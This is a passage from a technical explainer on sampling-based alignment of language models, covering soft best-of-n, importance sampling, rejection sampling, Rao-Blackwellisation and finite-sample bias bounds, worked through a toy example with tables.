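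For a fixed pool, β controls how much the reward matters. In the pool above, the rule returns D with probability 0.309 at β = 2, 0.544 at β = 1 and 0.846 at β = 0.5. As β goes to zero, this probability goes to 1 and the rule becomes best-of-N. As β goes to infinity, it falls to 1/8, D's share of the pool, and the output becomes an ordinary draw from the reference model. All these figures come from the same eight candidates and rewards, so a developer can try several values of β without generating or scoring more candidates.

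*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also gives the exact probability of returning an output y from a pool of n:

p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) × E[1/Ẑ_y],

where Ẑ_y is the mean unnormalised weight of a pool that contains y and n − 1 fresh draws. The target has 1/Z(x) in place of the last factor, and this is where the bias comes from. An output with a high reward inflates the estimate of Z in exactly those pools where it could be chosen. For pools of eight that contain D, Ẑ averages 5.51, although Z is 3.43, so SIR returns D too rarely. For pools that contain A the average is 3.12, so it returns A too often.

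The error thus shifts the output distribution toward the reference model. Phan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pool size, the KL divergence of SIR's output distribution from the proposal is at most that of the target. So by this measure, a small pool doesn't take the output further from the reference model than the target would, but it tilts the distribution less than the chosen β specifies.

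### Links to reinforcement learning

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, use this rule to connect two lines of work that developed separately: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model's parameters, and test-time scaling, which leaves them fixed and uses more computation on each answer. They show that, for a bounded reward, the output distribution of soft best-of-n converges to the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning problem with the same reward and β as the number of candidates n goes to infinity. Given the derivation of the tilted distribution, this result is the consistency of SIR, and it shows that both methods approximate the same target. Training requires a large computation once, and may stop short of the optimum because the network or the optimiser is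 imperfect. Resampling generates n candidates for every prompt and falls short because n is finite.

A second link is to reinforcement learning from internal feedback, in which a model judges its own answers and the reward is its confidence. Jiao and colleagues measure confidence by how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. With that reward, the best policy is a sharpened reference model, meaning its probabilities are raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. Soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution if the temperatures are suitably matched and the reference model already matches human preferences, meaning its probabilities are proportional to exp(r). That second condition is severe, so the equivalence offers little reassurance for a model that still needs alignment. In the toy case, it would require reference probabilities of 0.032, 0.087, 0.237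 and 0.644, but the reference model gives half its probability to A, the worst output. Sharpening that model would favour A even more, whereas tilting by the reward favours C and D.

They also propose a method they call RL-free alignment, which draws outputs from the reference model, weights them by exp(r/β), and trains a new model to give the weighted outputs high probability. Their note reports no experiments. BRAIn, published a year earlier, starts from the same weighted objective and finds that this objective needs a further correction to work well.

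### When another model supplies the candidates

Drawing every candidate from a large reference model is slow. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, let a small draft model write the candidates and then correct for the difference. The saving comes from an asymmetry in how language models run. The large model generates text one token after another, but it can compute the probability of a finished text in a single pass. The method adds the log-ratio to the reward,

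r̃(x,y) = r(x,y) + β [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)],

and applies soft best-of-n to r̃. This is SIR with the general weight formula, since r̃/β is log v(y).

For SNIS, the proposal must be able to produce everything that the target can. Owen points out that plain importance sampling needs this coverage only where f(y) is not zero, while SNIS needs it everywhere because the sum of its weights has to estimate all of Z. If the draft model in the toy case could never write D, plain importance sampling with the true weights would still estimate A's probability correctly at 0.146. SNIS would converge to 0.206, because D's share of Z would be missing from the denominator. The error would not be detectable from the weights, since D would never be sampled.

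Geuter and colleagues assume that the ratio p/q has a finite maximum, and argue that this is reasonable because a model sampled at a positive temperature gives every string some probability. This guarantees convergence in principle, but an output that the draft model generates once in a billion attempts is effectively impossible in practice.

Rowan and Khisti relax the requirement by drawing from several draft models, so that only their combined output has to cover the target. If K drafters contribute equally many candidates, their preferred weight puts the average of the drafters' probabilities in the denominator:

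v(y) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / [ (1/K) Σₖ qₖ(y|x) ].

An output that one drafter almost never generates then gets a moderate weight as long as another generates it often. But every drafter must score every candidate. Among valid weighting schemes, this one minimises their upper bound on the KL divergence from the target, though not necessarily the divergence itself. In their tests, three small models specialised in mathematics, general instructions and code performed about as well as a single well-chosen drafter with the same total number of candidates, so the benefit of using several is that it reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

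### Why long outputs make the weights uneven

Coverage is not enough for long texts. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

Small differences in probability at each token multiply into large differences in weight. If at every position the reference model chooses between two equally good words with probability 0.5 each, and the draft model chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then each first word multiplies a draft's weight by 0.83 and each second word multiplies it by 1.25. A 100-token draft contains about 60 first words on average, with a standard deviation of about five. A draft with 55 first words weighs 58 times as much as one with 65, although both have the same reward. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between drafts one standard deviation on either side of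 the average is a factor of about 10¹⁷. One candidate then holds practically all the weight, and the reward has almost no effect on which one it is.

Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times as long on average produces many late projects. Each project's weight is then a product of only ten ratios, yet one of 10,000 simulated projects had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where a delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. By analogy, a good drafter would differ from the reference model only where doing so makes a high reward more likely.

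Geuter and colleagues limit the problem by working one reasoning step at a time. They generate candidates for the next step, up to a blank line, choose one, and continue from there. Their reward model scores partial answers. The log-ratio then accumulates over a step instead of a whole solution. Their guarantee applies to a single step, and the method does not sample whole answers from π* unless the reward for a partial answer includes the future correction.

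Geuter and colleagues also add a safeguard: if the chosen candidate has r̃ below 0.5, the program discards it and runs soft best-of-n on candidates from the large model. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their temperature, in the notation used here, is 0.05, so even a step with a perfect reward fails the test once its log-ratio drops below −10. Over 100 tokens, a log-ratio of −10 means that the large model gives each token, on average, about 10% less probability than the small model does. They show an example in which the method rejects correct steps because the large model gives higher probability to different wording. Even so, the safeguard raised accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks, most clearly with few candidates. With 4 or 16 candidates per step, between 77% and 92% of the small model's steps passed.

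Another remedy is to mix in some candidates from the reference model. Owen calls the general technique a defensive mixture. If a fraction α of the candidates comes from p and the rest from q, the combined proposal is at least αp everywhere, so the ratio of p to it cannot exceed 1/α, however long the text. With α = 0.1, the ratio can raise a candidate's weight by at most a factor of ten. But the ratio has no lower bound, and in very long texts most of the draft model's candidates will have weights close to zero, so the estimate will depend on the tenth that came from the reference model.

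Pandey and colleagues average the token log-probabilities in their experiments instead of summing them. This stops the growth with length, and in the two-word example it shrinks the factor of 58 between the two drafts to 1.04. But the resulting weights are no longer importance weights for whole outputs. Almost no correction for the proposal remains, so the weighted pool approximates a tilted version of the draft model rather than of the reference model.

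## Why averaging over the accept-or-reject decisions lowers variance

Rejection sampling and SNIS can start from the same candidates and the same relative weights. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects each candidate by comparing its weight with a random number, while SNIS uses the weight itself. The random numbers contain no information about the target, so an estimate that depends on them is noisier than it needs to be. Averaging over the random numbers removes this noise, by the Rao–Blackwell theorem, and gives an estimator that is almost, but not exactly, SNIS.

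### The Rao-Blackwell inequality

Let δ be an estimate computed from some random quantities, and let T be a part of them. The conditional expectation E[δ | T] is the average of δ over the randomness that remains once T is known. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces δ with E[δ | T]. The mean stays the same, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging in one. The variance never rises:

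Var(E[δ | T]) ≤ Var(δ).

To prove this, split the deviation of δ from its mean into two parts:

δ − E[δ] = (δ − E[δ | T]) + (E[δ | T] − E[δ]).

Once T is known, the second part is a fixed number and the first part averages to zero, so their product averages to zero as well. Squaring both sides and averaging therefore gives the law of total variance,

Var(δ) = E[Var(δ | T)] + Var(E[δ | T]).

The first term on the right is an average of variances, so it can't be negative, and the inequality follows. That term is the exact reduction in variance, and it is zero only if T determines δ.

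C. R. Rao published the theorem in 1945 and David Blackwell found it independently in 1947, according to Paxton (2026) in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. Their version estimates an unknown parameter from data and requires T to be a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. Simulation usually involves no unknown parameter. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the inequality holds for any T, sufficient or not. In practice, we need to be able to compute E[δ | T].

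### From random decisions to weights

Draw n candidates from the proposal, and let Iᵢ be 1 if rejection sampling accepts candidate i and 0 if it doesn't. The rejection estimate of the average of f under the target is the mean over the accepted candidates:

Σᵢ Iᵢ f(yᵢ) / Σᵢ Iᵢ.

Once the candidates are known, the only randomness left is in the uniform draws behind the decisions. The average of Iᵢ over those draws is the acceptance probability w(yᵢ)/M. Put that probability in place of each Iᵢ, and the estimate becomes

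Σᵢ [w(yᵢ)/M] f(yᵢ) / Σᵢ [w(yᵢ)/M] = Σᵢ ŵᵢ f(yᵢ).

The envelope constant M and Z(x) cancel, leaving SNIS. The online textbook chapter *Importance Sampling* presents SNIS as rejection sampling with the hard threshold smoothed out.

The pool of eight in the toy case has four copies of A, two of B, and one each of C and D. Rejection sampling always accepts D, and accepts each A with probability 0.050, each B with probability 0.135, and C with probability 0.368. With probability 0.385 it accepts only D, and the estimate of D's probability is 1. It accepts one other candidate with probability 0.426, which gives an estimate of 1/2, and two others with probability 0.158, which gives 1/3. Rerunning rejection sampling on the same candidates and rewards would therefore often give a different estimate, while SNIS would give 0.544 every time.

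### The average of a ratio

The step from Iᵢ to w(yᵢ)/M averaged the numerator and the denominator separately. The Rao-Blackwell inequality applies to the estimate as a whole, which is a ratio, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In the pool above, the average of the rejection estimate over all possible decisions is

0.385 × 1 + 0.426 × 1/2 + 0.158 × 1/3 + … ≈ 0.658,

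which is well above 0.544. The true Rao-Blackwellised estimate for this pool is therefore 0.658.

Accepted candidates are independent draws from the target, so the rejection estimate is unbiased whenever at least one candidate is accepted, and averaging over the accept-or-reject decisions keeps it unbiased. SNIS is biased towards the reference model but always gives an estimate, whereas rejection sampling gives none for about 22% of pools of eight, because it rejects every candidate.

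In 1996, George Casella and Christian Robert derived the exact conditional expectation for the usual version of rejection sampling, which draws candidates until it has accepted t of them. Casella's *Statistical Inference and Monte Carlo Algorithms* gives the result. The last candidate must have been accepted, because its acceptance ended the run. For the earlier candidates, the calculation sums over every set of t − 1 that could have been accepted, weighting each set by its probability.

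The smallest interesting case has t = 2 and a run that ends at the third draw. Exactly one of the first two candidates passed. If they were C and B, the probability that it was C is

(0.368 × 0.865) / (0.368 × 0.865 + 0.135 × 0.632) ≈ 0.788,

where 0.865 and 0.632 are the probabilities of rejecting B and C. SNIS weights would split the two candidates 0.731 to 0.269 instead. With more candidates the number of sets explodes. A recursion brings the work down to order n² operations, but Douc and Robert (2009), in *A vanilla Rao-Blackwellization of Metropolis-Hastings algorithms*, report that people don't use the method in practice, partly because of this cost.

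Averaging each term separately takes much less computation, but the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. Casella shows that it can make the estimate much worse if the resulting weights aren't rescaled, because their total varies from run to run and the estimate is wrong even when f is a constant. He compared the alternatives by estimating the mean of a gamma distribution in 7,500 simulated runs. The table gives the percentage reduction in mean squared error relative to ordinary rejection sampling, and a negative number means a larger error.

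| Acceptance rate | Accepted samples | Exact conditional expectation | Term by term, unscaled | Term by term, rescaled | Importance weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 52.9 | −259.6 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 61.8 | −281.8 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

Rescaling the weights to a fixed total removes the harm. The rescaled importance weights, which are close to SNIS, even do slightly better than the exact conditional expectation, because they reduce variance while adding only a little bias. Casella also states a theorem that, for large samples, the rescaled term-by-term estimate has a mean squared error no higher than that of rejection sampling, whatever f is. For small samples, the evidence is only numerical.

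Statisticians had already found that lowering the variance of each term need not lower the variance of the total in Markov chain simulation also, where successive draws are correlated. Robert and Roberts (2021), in *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era*, recount that Charles Geyer objected to the name "Rao-Blackwellized" in 1994 because averaging conditional expectations along a chain can increase the variance. He suggested "averaging a conditional expectation" instead, but few people adopted the term.

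### How much large pools gain

With many candidates, the problem of the ratio goes away. Write μ for the true average of f under the target. The number of acceptances settles near n/M, so the error of the rejection estimate is approximately

(1/n) Σᵢ M Iᵢ (f(yᵢ) − μ),

and the error of SNIS is approximately

(1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) (f(yᵢ) − μ).

The SNIS error is now exactly the conditional expectation of the rejection error given the candidates, so the inequality applies in full. The variances per candidate, which we divide by n to get the variance of the estimate, are

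- rejection sampling: M × Var_π*(f) = E_π*[M (f(y) − μ)²];
- SNIS: E_π*[w(y) (f(y) − μ)²].

Doucet, in *Stat 535 C*, a set of lecture slides, derives the SNIS formula from a linear approximation to the ratio. Since w(y) never exceeds M, SNIS never has the larger variance. In the toy case, with β = 1 and M = 5.86, the figures are:

| Quantity estimated | Rejection sampling | SNIS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
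| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.086 | 8.4 |
| Probability of B | 1.06 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| Probability of C | 1.28 | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| Probability of D | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Average reward | 6.20 | 2.91 | 2.1 |

The last column is also the factor by which the candidate pool would have to grow for rejection sampling to match SNIS. With 100 candidates, switching from rejection sampling to SNIS lowers the standard error from 0.085 to 0.029 for A, but only from 0.110 to 0.097 for D.

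D gains so little because rejection sampling accepts every D, leaving no random decision about D to average over. Most of the uncertainty about D comes from how many copies the pool happens to contain, and no treatment of a given pool can remove that uncertainty. D's own term contributes 0.858 to both variances, so the saving comes only from the decisions about A, B and C. Averaging therefore helps least with rare, high-reward outputs like D, which alignment is meant to produce. By contrast, rejection sampling keeps only one A in twenty, so its estimate for A depends on the few that are accepted. When every A counts with a small weight instead, A's own term falls from 0.623 to 0.031.

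Averaging reduces variance very little when the accept-or-reject decisions are almost fixed in advance. If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones and β = 0.1, rejection sampling accepts every correct answer and about one wrong answer in 22,000, so its estimate nearly coincides with the SNIS estimate. Averaging helps more when the bound is loose. In the toy case, raising r_max from 3 to 4 multiplies every variance in the rejection column by e ≈ 2.72 and leaves the SNIS column unchanged.

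Doucet treats each candidate and its uniform draw as a pair, which makes rejection sampling a form of importance sampling on pairs, with weight M for accepted pairs and 0 for the rest. The variance of these weights is M − 1, or 4.86 in the toy case, against 1.64 for the ordinary importance weights. *Another look at rejection sampling through importance sampling* (Chen, 2005) also finds rejection sampling inferior, using the χ² distance between proposal and target, which equals the variance of the weights. Doucet recommends importance sampling for computing averages.

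That advice assumes that drawing and scoring candidates takes most of the work. If evaluating f takes most of it instead, for example because a person has to read each output, rejection sampling needs f only for the accepted candidates. Its variance per evaluation is then Var_π*(f), which is 0.207 for D and 0.125 for A. SNIS evaluates f on every candidate, so its variance per evaluation is still 0.94 for D and 0.086 for A. Rejection sampling would therefore be much better for D and somewhat worse for A.

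Averaging over the accept-or-reject decisions lowers the variance of estimated averages, but it doesn't bring a single returned output any closer to the target. With a valid M, the first accepted candidate follows the target exactly, while a candidate resampled from a weighted pool follows it only approximately. The lower variance helps a training method that needs an average, such as the gradient in BRAIn, but not a chatbot that has to show one answer. BRAIn lowers the variance further by subtracting a baseline.

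### Weighted voting among answers

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, at IBM, use the link between the two procedures to choose among several answers to one question. They start from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the answer with the highest expected similarity to the other answers a model might give. If similarity is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote. Their method, Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk decoding, takes the expectation under the tilted distribution instead of the model's own. Writing s(y, y′) for the similarity, it returns the candidate y′ with the highest value of

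Q(y′) = Σᵢ ŵᵢ s(yᵢ, y′), with ŵᵢ = a(yᵢ) / Σⱼ a(yⱼ),

where a(y) is the acceptance probability from rejection sampling.

Suppose the eight outputs in the pool are solutions to a mathematics problem, where A and B end in "12" and C and D end in "15". A majority vote returns 12 by six votes to two. At β = 1, the two solutions ending in 15 hold 74% of the total weight, so the weighted vote returns 15. Raising β moves the weighted vote towards the plain majority vote, and lowering β moves it towards best-of-N.

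Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues describe the formula both as Rao-Blackwellised rejection sampling and as SNIS, and call the two identical. This is true if the numerator and denominator are averaged separately. The exact conditional expectation is different. Jones's step-by-step derivation, which they cite, ends in the sum over sets of accepted candidates. The vote relies on the ordinary convergence of SNIS, so it doesn't need the two to be identical.

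Their rewards come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1. They first define the acceptance probability of a solution as the product of acceptance probabilities for its steps. In practice they average the step scores, so for a solution with T steps and scores c₁, …, c_T,

a(y) = exp( (1/β) × (1/T) Σₜ (cₜ − 1) ).

Averaging keeps the formula from penalising long solutions for their length. At β = 0.1, a ten-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step has an acceptance probability of 0.368 by this formula, but 0.000045 by the plain product. The formula also uses the highest possible score, 1, as its upper bound, so there is no need to guess M. The generator serves as its own reference model throughout, which removes the log-ratio from the weights. Initial experiments with a strong teacher as the reference model showed no big advantage.

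### Stopping when enough samples would have passed

The acceptance probabilities a(yᵢ) are still useful after M has cancelled from the weights, because their sum is the number of candidates that rejection sampling would accept on average. The efficient version by Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues draws candidates one at a time until this sum reaches a chosen count t. It therefore needs fewer draws for easy questions, on which the model produces high-scoring solutions, than for hard ones.

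The program needs a known bound on the reward. The paper's general formula uses the maximum reward over all possible outputs, which is usually unknown for a learned reward. If the program used the highest reward drawn so far instead, it would always accept the first candidate, and with t = 1 it would stop after one draw on every question.

This stopping rule mostly reduces the bias of SNIS, although stopping based on the data often introduces bias because a run can end when its estimate happens to look good. The bias of SNIS comes from fluctuations in its denominator, the sum of the weights. Under the stopping rule, that sum always ends between t and t + 1, so it fluctuates much less. In the toy case with t = 1, the rule draws 7.1 candidates on average, and its estimates of D's probability average 0.266, compared with 0.194 for a fixed pool of eight and a true value of 0.293. A run stops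 as soon as it draws a D, before other candidates can dilute it, and a run without one usually continues. Single estimates are still very noisy, because 64% of these runs end without a D and estimate its probability as zero.

*Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (Khribch, 2026) explains a method from Tiziano Bozzi's thesis that also replaces a fixed sample size with a threshold. The method's bias shrinks as 1/N², where N is the sample size, whereas the bias of ordinary SNIS shrinks as 1/N.

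In the IBM experiments, a cap limits this benefit, because the program draws at most ten candidates for each accepted sample requested. If all solutions to a question had the same average score, the cap would take effect below a score of 0.77 at β = 0.1, and below 0.998 at β = 0.001. Once it takes effect, the pool has a fixed size again, and the usual bias returns on the questions whose solutions get low scores from the reward model.

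### What the voting experiments found

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming tasks. They generated solutions with Qwen-2.5-math (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Granite 3.3 (2 and 8 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They drew 256 solutions per problem and divided them into separate groups, so that a test with 16 solutions could run 16 times. They used 500 other mathematics problems to choose β, which was 0.1 for most pairs of generator and reward model, 0.01 for Phi-4 and 0.001 for the smaller Qwen model.

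The baselines were best-of-N, an unweighted vote, and a vote weighted by the average step score itself. On MATH-500 the new method mostly equalled or beat the best baseline, and which baseline was best depended on the models:

- With the larger Qwen model, it matched or slightly beat the score-weighted vote.
- With the smaller Qwen model, best-of-N was far ahead of the score-weighted vote, and the new method came close to best-of-N.
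- With the Granite models, it beat the score-weighted vote, especially with the smaller generator and many samples.
- With Phi-4, it had a small advantage.

On HumanEval, where similarity was measured by text overlap, the method performed close to best-of-N, the strongest baseline. It had an advantage with the smaller Granite model and many samples.

Much of this robustness comes from the choice of β. At β = 0.001, a solution whose average score is 0.01 below the best gets about 1/22,000 of the best solution's weight, so the "vote" with the small Qwen model is close to best-of-N. A method that has majority voting and best-of-N as limiting cases should, once tuned, do about as well as the better of the two. The experiments also don't include a vote among candidates accepted by actual accept-or-reject decisions, so they don't measure how much averaging over those decisions contributed.

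The stopping rule worked best where the reward model's scores tracked difficulty. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues call a generator and its reward model calibrated if harder problems get more draws and the extra draws improve accuracy. The larger Qwen model and its reward model were very well calibrated. At one setting, the rule drew a single solution for all but the hardest 15% of problems, and accuracy for a small number of samples rose considerably. The small Qwen model and the Granite models were less well calibrated but still benefited. Phi-4 had the worst calibration on mathematics, and the rule did only as well there as drawing a fixed number of samples. There was no calibration on HumanEval. The reward model was trained on mathematics and gave code very low scores, which led the rule to draw far too many samples.

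These failures occur because the sum is high whenever the reward model scores the candidates highly, whether or not they are correct, so an overconfident reward model will stop the search early on wrong answers. The reported savings are in number of samples, not in time, since drawing solutions one by one loses the speed of generating them in parallel.

### Conditioning on prefixes to estimate the KL divergence

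Amini and colleagues apply Rao-Blackwellisation to the penalty KL(π ‖ p) in the alignment objective, where π is the model being trained. The standard estimate averages log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] over outputs drawn from π. It is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. John Schulman proposed a popular alternative that adds p(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each term, which makes every term non-negative.

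The log-ratio of an output is a sum over its tokens. At each position, the standard estimate uses only the token that π happened to draw. Amini and colleagues keep the prefix, the text drawn so far, and average over every token that could have come next:

Σₜ Σ_v π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log[ π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ],

where v runs over the vocabulary. Each inner sum is the exact KL divergence between two next-token distributions, so the estimate is never negative, and it remains unbiased. The extra arithmetic is small compared with generating the text, because running a model on a prefix yields its probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway.

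Their Theorem 5 states that the variance of this estimate is never higher than that of the standard one. This is too strong, for the reason Casella and Geyer gave decades earlier. Each position has its own prefix, so the inequality applies to each term but not to their sum. Suppose π produces the two-token strings "av" and "bv" with probability 1/2 each, and p produces "av", "aw" and "bv" with probability 1/3 each. The log-ratio is log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 for either output of π, so the standard estimate is always exact. The prefix version gives 0.059 for the first token, then adds 0.693 after an "a" and 0 after a "b", so its estimates are either 0.752 or 0.059, though they still average 0.405.

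In this example the log-ratio of the first token cancels the later difference, and averaging over the first token removes this cancellation. Averaging evidently works better on ordinary text. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, trained it to write positive ones, and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per estimate, the standard and prefix methods both gave a divergence of 6.76, but the prefix method lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 and so roughly halved the variance. Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few outputs that the trained model rarely writes had very large ratios.

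They then used the prefix method for the gradient of the penalty during reinforcement learning. Across five runs, reward and divergence varied much less than with the standard gradient. They also trained 18 models with each method, for values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The prefix method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5. The task was small, with a 2019 model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Paxton says such estimators are not yet standard in training language models from human feedback, partly because summing over the vocabulary takes more computation and existing baselines are adequate.

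## How far a finite number of candidates falls short

SNIS and SIR match the target only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Rejection sampling also becomes inexact if it must stop after a fixed number of candidates. With a few dozen candidates, all three usually give high-reward outputs too little probability, and the shortfall grows as the importance weights become more uneven.

### The leading bias of SNIS

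Write μ for the true average of f under the target. Subtracting μ from the SNIS estimate leaves a ratio:

error = [(1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ)(f(yᵢ) − μ)] / [(1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ)].

Over all possible pools, the numerator averages to zero and the denominator, call it W, averages to one. In a large pool W is close to 1, so dividing by W is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − (W − 1). The average error is then minus the covariance of the numerator and the denominator. Since the candidates are independent, that covariance is 1/n times its value for a single candidate, which gives

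bias ≈ −(1/n) E_q[w(y)² (f(y) − μ)] = −(1/n) E_π*[w(y)(f(y) − μ)].

To get the bias in one output's estimated probability, let f be 1 for that output and 0 for the rest:

bias for y ≈ −(1/n) π*(y|x) (w(y) − ρ), where ρ = E_π*[w(y)].

The constant ρ is the average weight under the target, and it also equals the average squared weight under the proposal. Outputs with weights above ρ get too little probability, and outputs with weights below it get too much. In the toy case ρ is 2.64:

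| Output | Weight | Bias × n | Target probability | Average estimate with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | +0.34 | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| B | 0.79 | +0.44 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| C | 2.16 | +0.16 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| D | 5.86 | −0.94 | 0.293 | 0.278 |

Only D, the best output, loses probability. The formula is an approximation for large pools. With eight candidates, it gives an average estimate of 0.175 for D, whereas the exact average is 0.194.

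The same numbers apply to SIR, which returns candidate i with probability ŵᵢ. For a given pool, the probability that SIR returns D is the total normalised weight of the copies of D, which is the SNIS estimate of D's target probability. The bias of that estimate is therefore the difference between SIR's probability of returning D, averaged over pools, and D's target probability.

This bias hardly matters when estimating a single average. With 100 candidates, the SNIS estimate for D has a standard error of 0.097 and a bias of only 0.009. The bias matters more in training, which averages over thousands of prompts with a small pool of candidates for each, because averaging cancels most of the noise but leaves the bias.

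*Importance Sampling*, a 2015 survey by Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (not the textbook chapter of the same name), bounds the worst bias over all bounded functions f by a constant times ρ/n. Shin and colleagues use this to show that SIR's total variation distance from the target is at most 6ρ/n. In the toy case, this bound is about 16/n, while the actual distance is close to 0.94/n.

### Convergence rates for soft best-of-n

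Soft best-of-n is SIR with the reference model as proposal, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds its error for every pool size. The KL divergence of the target from the output distribution is at most

log(1 + (ρ − 1)/n),

which falls roughly as 1/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ρ − 1 is at most sinh²(1/(2β)). That is 0.27 at β = 1 but about 5,500 at β = 0.1. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1, β must be at least 1/log(1 + 0.4n), which is 0.30 for a pool of 64. A pool of a million only lowers it to 0.08.

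The paper also bounds the loss of expected reward, as a fraction of the target's expected reward, by (w_max − 1)/(w_max − 1 + n), where w_max is the weight of an output with the highest possible reward. In the toy case with 64 candidates, the bound is 7% and the actual loss is about 2%.

A further theorem in the paper puts a lower limit of order 1/√n on the total variation distance. This can't be right in general, because the bias formula gives an error of order 1/n whenever there are finitely many outputs, and Shin and colleagues find the same 1/n rate in a two-output example. The weighted pool itself does have an error of order 1/√n, because its candidates are drawn at random, but these random errors average out in the distribution of the returned output. The paper's argument that its 1/n rate for the KL divergence is the best possible relies on this theorem, so it fails too. The upper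 bounds remain valid but are loose for large pools. In the toy case, the divergence falls as about 2.4/n², and at n = 64 it is roughly 0.0006, while the upper bound is 0.025.

### Rejection sampling with a fixed budget

Suppose a developer allows n candidates and picks a threshold M without knowing the largest weight. The sampler accepts each candidate with probability w(y)/M, or 1 if the ratio exceeds 1, and returns the first one it accepts. If it rejects all n, it returns one of them anyway.

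A low M clips the large weights. The amount of target probability lost in this way is

e(M) = E_q[max(w(y) − M, 0)].

A high M avoids clipping but makes it more likely that the sampler rejects everything. A single candidate passes with probability (1 − e(M))/M, and the total variation distance from the target is at most

e(M) + [1 − (1 − e(M))/M]ⁿ.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* has a slightly looser version, with 2e(M) + exp(−n/M) up to a constant factor. The toy case shows the trade-off:

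| M | Clipping e(M) | Chance of rejecting all 8 | Bound, n = 8 | Bound, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.001 | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| 2.4 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 0.128 | 0.221 | 0.093 |
| 5.86 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.001 |

The best threshold is less than half the true maximum weight with eight candidates, and equals the true maximum with 64. A developer can't determine the best threshold from a pool of candidates, because it depends on Z(x) and on weights that may not have appeared yet.

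This analysis goes back to Block and Polyanskiy's *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023). They asked how many candidates a program needs to pick one whose distribution is within ε of the target when the weights may have no upper bound. Their proof removes from the target every output whose weight exceeds M, applies ordinary rejection sampling to the rest, and adds the errors from the two steps. The program needs about (ρ − 1)/ε candidates, ignoring logarithmic factors, when only the variance of the weights, ρ − 1, is known, and about exp(KL/ε) when only the KL divergence is known.

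They also prove that no other selection rule could do much better in the worst case. Any rule that returns one of n candidates returns y with probability at most n·q(y|x), because y must be among the candidates. The error is therefore at least e(n). In the toy case with four candidates, this lower bound is 0.093.

### Estimating Z from pilot samples

Rohatgi and colleagues use a version of rejection sampling, adapted from earlier work by Foster and colleagues, that estimates the missing constant first. Given a threshold M and a tolerated failure probability δ, it works as follows:

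1. Draw 4M log(4/δ) pilot candidates and take the mean of their unnormalised weights v(y) as an estimate Ẑ.
2. Draw up to the same number of fresh candidates, accept each with probability v(y)/(ẐM), capped at 1, and return the first accepted one.
3. If none passes, return one more fresh candidate.

If M is at least four times the largest weight, the output is within total variation distance δ of the target. In the toy case with δ = 0.01, this guarantee allows for about 1,120 candidates, whereas a sampler given the true maximum would need 25 to have a 99% chance of accepting one.

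Shin and colleagues invert the rule so that a fixed number of candidates determines M. With 64 candidates, 31 go to the pilot, and M stays below 5.6 for any δ. In the toy case this is less than D's weight, so the sampler clips D unless the pilot overestimates Z.

### Uniform Race

Shin and colleagues instead propose Uniform Race, which needs no threshold. For each candidate, it draws an independent number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, divides the candidate's weight by uᵢ, and returns the candidate with the largest quotient. This method, too, works with unnormalised weights.

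The quotient w/u is above M exactly when u is below w/M, which is rejection sampling's acceptance test with threshold M, so one race covers every threshold. For an output y and a level s above w(y), the quotient exceeds s with probability w(y)/s, so its probability density at s is w(y)/s². Multiplying by q(y|x), the probability of drawing y, gives π*(y|x)/s². So if the largest quotient is s, the returned output follows the target restricted to outputs with weights below s. When s is above the largest possible weight w_max, the restriction excludes nothing, and the output is an exact draw from the target.

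An error can arise only if all n quotients are below w_max, so

total variation distance ≤ (1 − 1/w_max)ⁿ.

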